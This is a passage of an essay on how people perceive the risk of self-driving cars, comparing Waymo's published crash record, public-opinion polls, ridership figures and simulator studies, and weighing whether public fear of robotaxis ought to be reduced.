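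Avetisyan's team also asked about 19 emotions and grouped them into confidence, anxiety, hostility and loneliness. In their model, a faultless ride raised trust by 1.85 points. Confidence accounted for 47 per cent of this increase, anxiety for 18 per cent and hostility for 11 per cent, each estimated separately. These shares depend on the assumption that emotions affect trust rather than the reverse, although people reported both at the same time. Heart rate was higher during the faulty ride, but skin conductance did not differ.

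The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to. A claim that a system is reliable concerns what people are relying on, and it can affect how they perceive a drive in which nothing contradicts it. It would be surprising if a general statistic still had that effect after people saw a car stuck at roadworks.

### Whether this is Bauer's concept

Like Bauer's perceived risk, momentary perceived risk concerns a possible loss and is subjective, so a passenger can be terrified in a car that is in full control. But Bauer wrote about consumers deciding what to do, and a passenger in the middle of a drive is not choosing between products. The feeling is closer to anxiety, which Taylor placed after the judgement of risk, though it may come before the passenger has judged anything.

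Sometimes, though, there is a choice during the drive. A Level 2 driver constantly decides whether to let the car carry on or to brake, and felt danger is a reason to brake. This is risk handling in Roselius's sense, though it takes a second rather than a week. Van Elburg's participants had a red emergency button, and none of them used it. Relational risk is closer still to Bauer's theory, because a person could choose not to rely on the system next time.

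Little is known about how a frightening moment affects that later decision. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that researchers have not formalised how riding in these cars threatens trust, perceived safety and acceptance. In the Delft simulator, events that felt more dangerous were followed by lower trust, with a correlation of −0.92 between event averages and −0.65 across individual ratings. But trust rose over the whole session, from 6.8 to 7.9 out of 10, presumably because nearly every frightening event ended well. Willingness to hand over control stayed at 6.6, so people can come to trust a car more without wanting to let it drive more, at least after one session.

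If people remember the worst moment best, one late stop could count for more than an hour of smooth driving. Felt danger would then matter commercially even where it is a poor guide to safety. He and colleagues suggest building their model into the software that plans the car's path, so that it avoids manoeuvres that feel risky. Leaving larger gaps to other vehicles would often make the ride safer as well as calmer. But a Level 2 driver who never feels uneasy has less reason to keep watching the road.

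## Perceived risk, the safety record and actual use

Ten years ago, people who worried about driverless cars had no safety record to check. The largest operator of driverless taxis now has one, so researchers can compare people's fears with how often its cars crash and how many people ride in them.

### The crash record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crashes alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives the rates Waymo reports per million miles.

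| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Someone suffered any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault and injuries to anyone inside or outside the car. Waymo had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Its advantage was smallest in rear-end collisions, which make up about half of its injury crashes, though the figures don't show who ran into whom.

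Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but its crash counts come from reports that the federal road safety regulator requires, and anyone can download them. The estimate for human drivers involves more judgement. Human drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises their recorded rate to compensate. Without the correction, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74 per cent, compared with 82 per cent with it.

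The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* suggests that new cars with modern safety technology would be a fairer comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that made this comparison using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so old cars explain very little of the difference.

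A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more useful to many people, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. A careful driver who thinks robotaxis look too safe when compared with the average driver is partly right, but she can't work out from the published figures how much difference it makes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own count for *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using crashes that operators reported between 2021 and 2024 and including only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. For injury crashes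 alone, the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The result has also been steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes.

Outsiders cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for the other companies. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, and ten involving Zoox, which Amazon owns, but neither company discloses its mileage. An objective risk figure therefore exists only for Waymo's cars in a few cities, while most polls ask about "self-driving cars" in general.

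Waymo's record also has gaps. It covers no cities with much snow, and the estimate for human drivers leaves out freeways and cannot be adjusted for the time of day. The record is also too small to show much about deaths alone. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so an ordinary fleet would be expected to have about three over Waymo's distance, and the actual number could easily be one or five by chance.

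### Fear while the record grew

If perceived risk followed the safety record, it should have fallen by now. AAA, the American motoring association, has polled people about riding in self-driving cars for about a decade. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reports that 78 per cent said they were afraid to in 2017, the same as the year before. *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* (Telematics Wire) gives 55 per cent for 2022, 68 per cent for 2023 and 66 per cent for 2024, and InsideEVs gives 61 per cent for 2025.

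The share of people who said they were afraid fell by seven points between 2023 and 2025, while driverless taxis became an ordinary sight in several cities. That drop is barely larger than sampling error could produce. The 2025 poll had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the margin on the difference between two such polls is about six points. Fear was also still higher in 2025 than in 2022. The early figures are harder to compare with the later ones because about a quarter of the people polled in 2024 and 2025 said they were unsure, and some of them might have said they were afraid if they had had to choose.

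Other repeated polls also found little or no improvement. In Gallup's October 2025 poll, 13 per cent of Americans thought driverless vehicles the safest option, down from 18 per cent in 2018, according to the Miami Herald. *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), by the market research company JD Power, scores Americans' confidence in these vehicles out of 100. The score was 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Confidence barely changed even though the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 to 58 per cent.

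All of these polls use new respondents each time, but 316 people happened to answer the AAA Foundation's survey both in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Zhang and colleagues report which level of automation each of them preferred both times. Weighted by the size of each starting group, their figures show that about 35 per cent moved to a lower level, 23 per cent moved to a higher one and the rest did not change. Some of this movement is the usual drift towards the middle when people answer the same question twice, but that alone would not produce a net move downward. The 316 are not a representative sample, but their answers are the nearest thing to a record of people changing their minds.

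Fear has not followed the safety record, perhaps because few people come across the record, and perhaps also because someone can believe Waymo's figures and still be afraid of "a self-driving car", which could be any company's. Some of the unease is not about crashes. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars, but *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons fear job losses most, a possible loss that would seldom fall on the passenger.

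### After a publicised crash

The best evidence on the effect of publicised crashes comes from 2018. In March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla driver died in California with the car's assistance system switched on. Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* reports that 73 per cent of 1,014 adults in an AAA poll that April were afraid to ride in a driverless vehicle. AAA's previous poll, a few months earlier, had found 63 per cent. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports that the figure was still 71 per cent a year later, so the effect lasted more than a few weeks.

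AAA also linked the 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 to well-publicised incidents. This explanation is less convincing, because a later incident was not followed by another rise. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise lost its permit and the case was in the news for months, yet AAA's figure was two points lower in 2024 than in 2023, possibly because most people whom such news can frighten were already afraid.

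I think it was reasonable to be more afraid after the 2018 crash. Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles. At the usual death rate for human drivers, the chance of a death in that distance is a few per cent, so the crash was evidence that those cars were more dangerous than a normal driver. A single death after 271 million miles would be much weaker evidence. Headlines about the two would be much the same, because news reports of a crash seldom mention the distance driven without one.

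### Riding and disapproving

Ridership has grown much faster than approval. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 a week in 11 American cities, according to the industry group NetChoice. California's regulator publishes monthly figures, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Rides for the quarter as a whole, though, were 3 per cent below the previous quarter.

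These numbers are compatible with widespread fear because a small share of the population can account for all the rides. September's rides come to about 357,000 a week. If a typical customer takes two a week, that is fewer than 180,000 customers, or less than half a per cent of Californians.

Stated preferences also describe a choice that people rarely face. In a YouGov poll of 1,002 Americans, 78 per cent said they would pick a taxi with a human driver over a robotaxi at the same price and convenience. In practice, the robotaxi may be cheaper or nearer, or the passenger may prefer not to talk to anybody. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that in 2026 Americans' impression of the company got worse while more of them considered using it. This makes sense if people weigh their unease against other things rather than simply choosing whatever feels least risky.

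Stated willingness can also exceed actual use. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in early 2026. About 25 per cent said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, but only 7 per cent had ridden in one. Much of this gap must exist because most Americans live where no such service runs. Lack of access does not explain all of it, because in Los Angeles County, where Waymo runs, only 5 per cent of 1,280 residents had recently used a driverless service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

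Even the number of people who have ridden in a driverless car is uncertain. Gallup put the share at 10 per cent in October 2025, but *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports 5 per cent from a survey of 5,119 adults four months later. The share who have ever ridden in one is unlikely to have halved in that time. Some of Gallup's respondents may have counted a friend's Tesla or an airport shuttle.

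Early riders were disproportionately young, highly educated and male. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.8 per cent of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Among people with graduate degrees, 18.1 per cent had ridden, compared with 3.1 per cent of those with some college education, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have done so. Some of these differences reflect who lives in San Francisco and can afford taxis.

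### What a ride changes

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much less afraid of them. In Bishop's figures, 40 per cent of riders would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5 per cent of other people. JD Power (2024) found that 76 per cent of robotaxi riders were confident, compared with 20 per cent of the general public. A spokesman for AAA in Idaho expects that fears "may quickly subside" as people try the cars.

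However, the people who ride are likely to be those who were already comfortable. Suppose 25 of 100 adults would be comfortable riding alone, the same share as in Batur and Pendyala's survey. If five of them and two of the other 75 take a ride, and riding changes nobody's mind, then five of the seven riders (71 per cent) and 20 of the 93 non-riders (22 per cent) are comfortable. Batur and Pendyala found 72 and 21 per cent. Self-selection alone could therefore produce their numbers, even though riding is, as they report, the strongest predictor of comfort.

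JD Power found that in cities with robotaxis, 34 per cent of people who had never ridden in one were confident, 14 points more than the general public. Riding in one can't explain the difference, but seeing the cars every day may have made people more confident, or the companies may have started in places where people already liked new technology.

Measuring the same people before and after a ride avoids most of the problem. In *Road tests of self-driving vehicles*, Liu, Xu and Zhao (2019) questioned 300 people before and after they rode in a Level 3 car that was driving itself. Feelings and trust in the people responsible for the cars affected acceptance more than judgements of risk and benefit did. Perceived benefit, trust and pleasant feelings predicted intention to use a self-driving car, but perceived risk did not. Trust may have accounted for the effect of perceived risk, as it seems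 to in surveys.

Post, Ünal and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining acceptance and acceptability of connected automated vehicles*, put 46 people in a driving simulator in Groningen, in the Netherlands. After the drive, participants rated the automated car as safer and more trustworthy than they had before. Safety was more closely related to their opinion of the car before the drive, while pleasure and usefulness were more closely related to their willingness to use it afterwards. This may mean that perceived risk mostly affects whether people take a first ride, and the quality of that ride affects whether they take a second, but the sample was small and the result may not hold outside the simulator.

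Busy traffic made no difference to how safe the car seemed. This is a little worrying, because it suggests that simply being driven reassured people. As with the home battery, a smooth trial is little evidence of safety, and the same drive would presumably have reassured them about an unsafe car too.

Messages seem to have less effect than rides. For *A simple model for complex technology*, Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker (2025) surveyed 1,250 people about shared automated vehicles. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results, so they could not quietly drop a disappointing one. They designed information to raise trust, perceived usefulness or comfort with sharing, and tested every combination of the three, including none, in eight groups (a 2 × 2 × 2 design).

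None of the messages had a significant effect. If about half of the sample received each kind, a simple comparison would usually have detected a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, so any effect was small. The researchers conclude that stronger interventions are necessary. They also note that some pilot services have lowered trust, probably because the vehicles seemed immature. That fits the experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues, in which the effect of favourable information had mostly disappeared after people watched two rides.

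### Whether perceived risk ought to be lowered

Some people think the remaining fear causes deaths by holding back automated cars. Over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars had about three. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, and it cites medical professionals who call such a record a public health breakthrough. NetChoice argues that decades of enforcement and public service advertising have only slightly reduced human inattention, whereas an automated car removes it. On this view, each year that frightened voters delay a permit leads to avoidable injuries.

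This is a strong argument, although the benefit is smaller than the headline figures. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. If that were true everywhere, the rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become about 1.29 per million miles with a passenger aboard. That is 66 per cent below the human rate, rather than 82 per cent, if the alternative is a private car driven by its owner. The benefit also depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled, because a robotaxi prevents far more harm when it replaces a drunk man's drive home than when it replaces a train journey.

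A difference of 0.2 serious crashes per million miles lowers the chance of a serious crash on a four-mile trip by 0.8 in a million. A woman who declines the ride because the empty driver's seat upsets her gives up almost no safety, and it seems unfair to call her irrational. The lives saved add up only over many millions of rides, so the safety record is a better argument for permits than for persuading her to ride.

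Others worry that perceived risk may fall while real risk does not. Level 2 systems, which need a driver who watches the road, are the obvious example. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 drivers came to trust Level 2 more and worry less about it, while they trusted Levels 4 and 5 less, despite the good crash record of that kind of system.

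Overreliance can also affect people outside the car. About one in five of Batur and Pendyala's respondents said they would be more willing to cross the road in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, and people who had ridden in one were about three times as likely to say so. That may be sensible in front of a Waymo, but it would be unwise to do the same in front of a car whose maker publishes no safety data.

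Another reason for caution is that the safety record is short and narrow. Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call even Waymo's data incomplete. In JD Power's 2026 release, Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for moving deliberately and expanding only where evidence supports confidence. Waymo is now expanding into new places, and it stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026. Someone who waits to see how it performs in those settings is acting much like Arndt's coffee buyers, who asked around before buying.

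I find the first side more convincing about Waymo's passengers in the cities where it has driven for years. They have nothing to supervise, so they can hardly rely on the car too much, and there is good evidence that Waymo is safer. The second side is right about Level 2 and about companies that do not disclose their mileage. A campaign telling people that "self-driving cars are safe" would probably be taken to apply to all of these cars. Requiring every operator to publish its mileage seems better, because it would give people a reason to fear some cars less and others more.

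Bauer's theory concerns only perceived risk. A risk reliever is anything that reassures the buyer, so a famous brand and better brakes both count, though only the brakes prevent crashes. The theory also doesn't cover bystanders. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, but pedestrians are not consumers in Bauer's terms. This is true even when their perception of the risk affects what they do, as when someone steps off the kerb because she has heard that these cars always stop.
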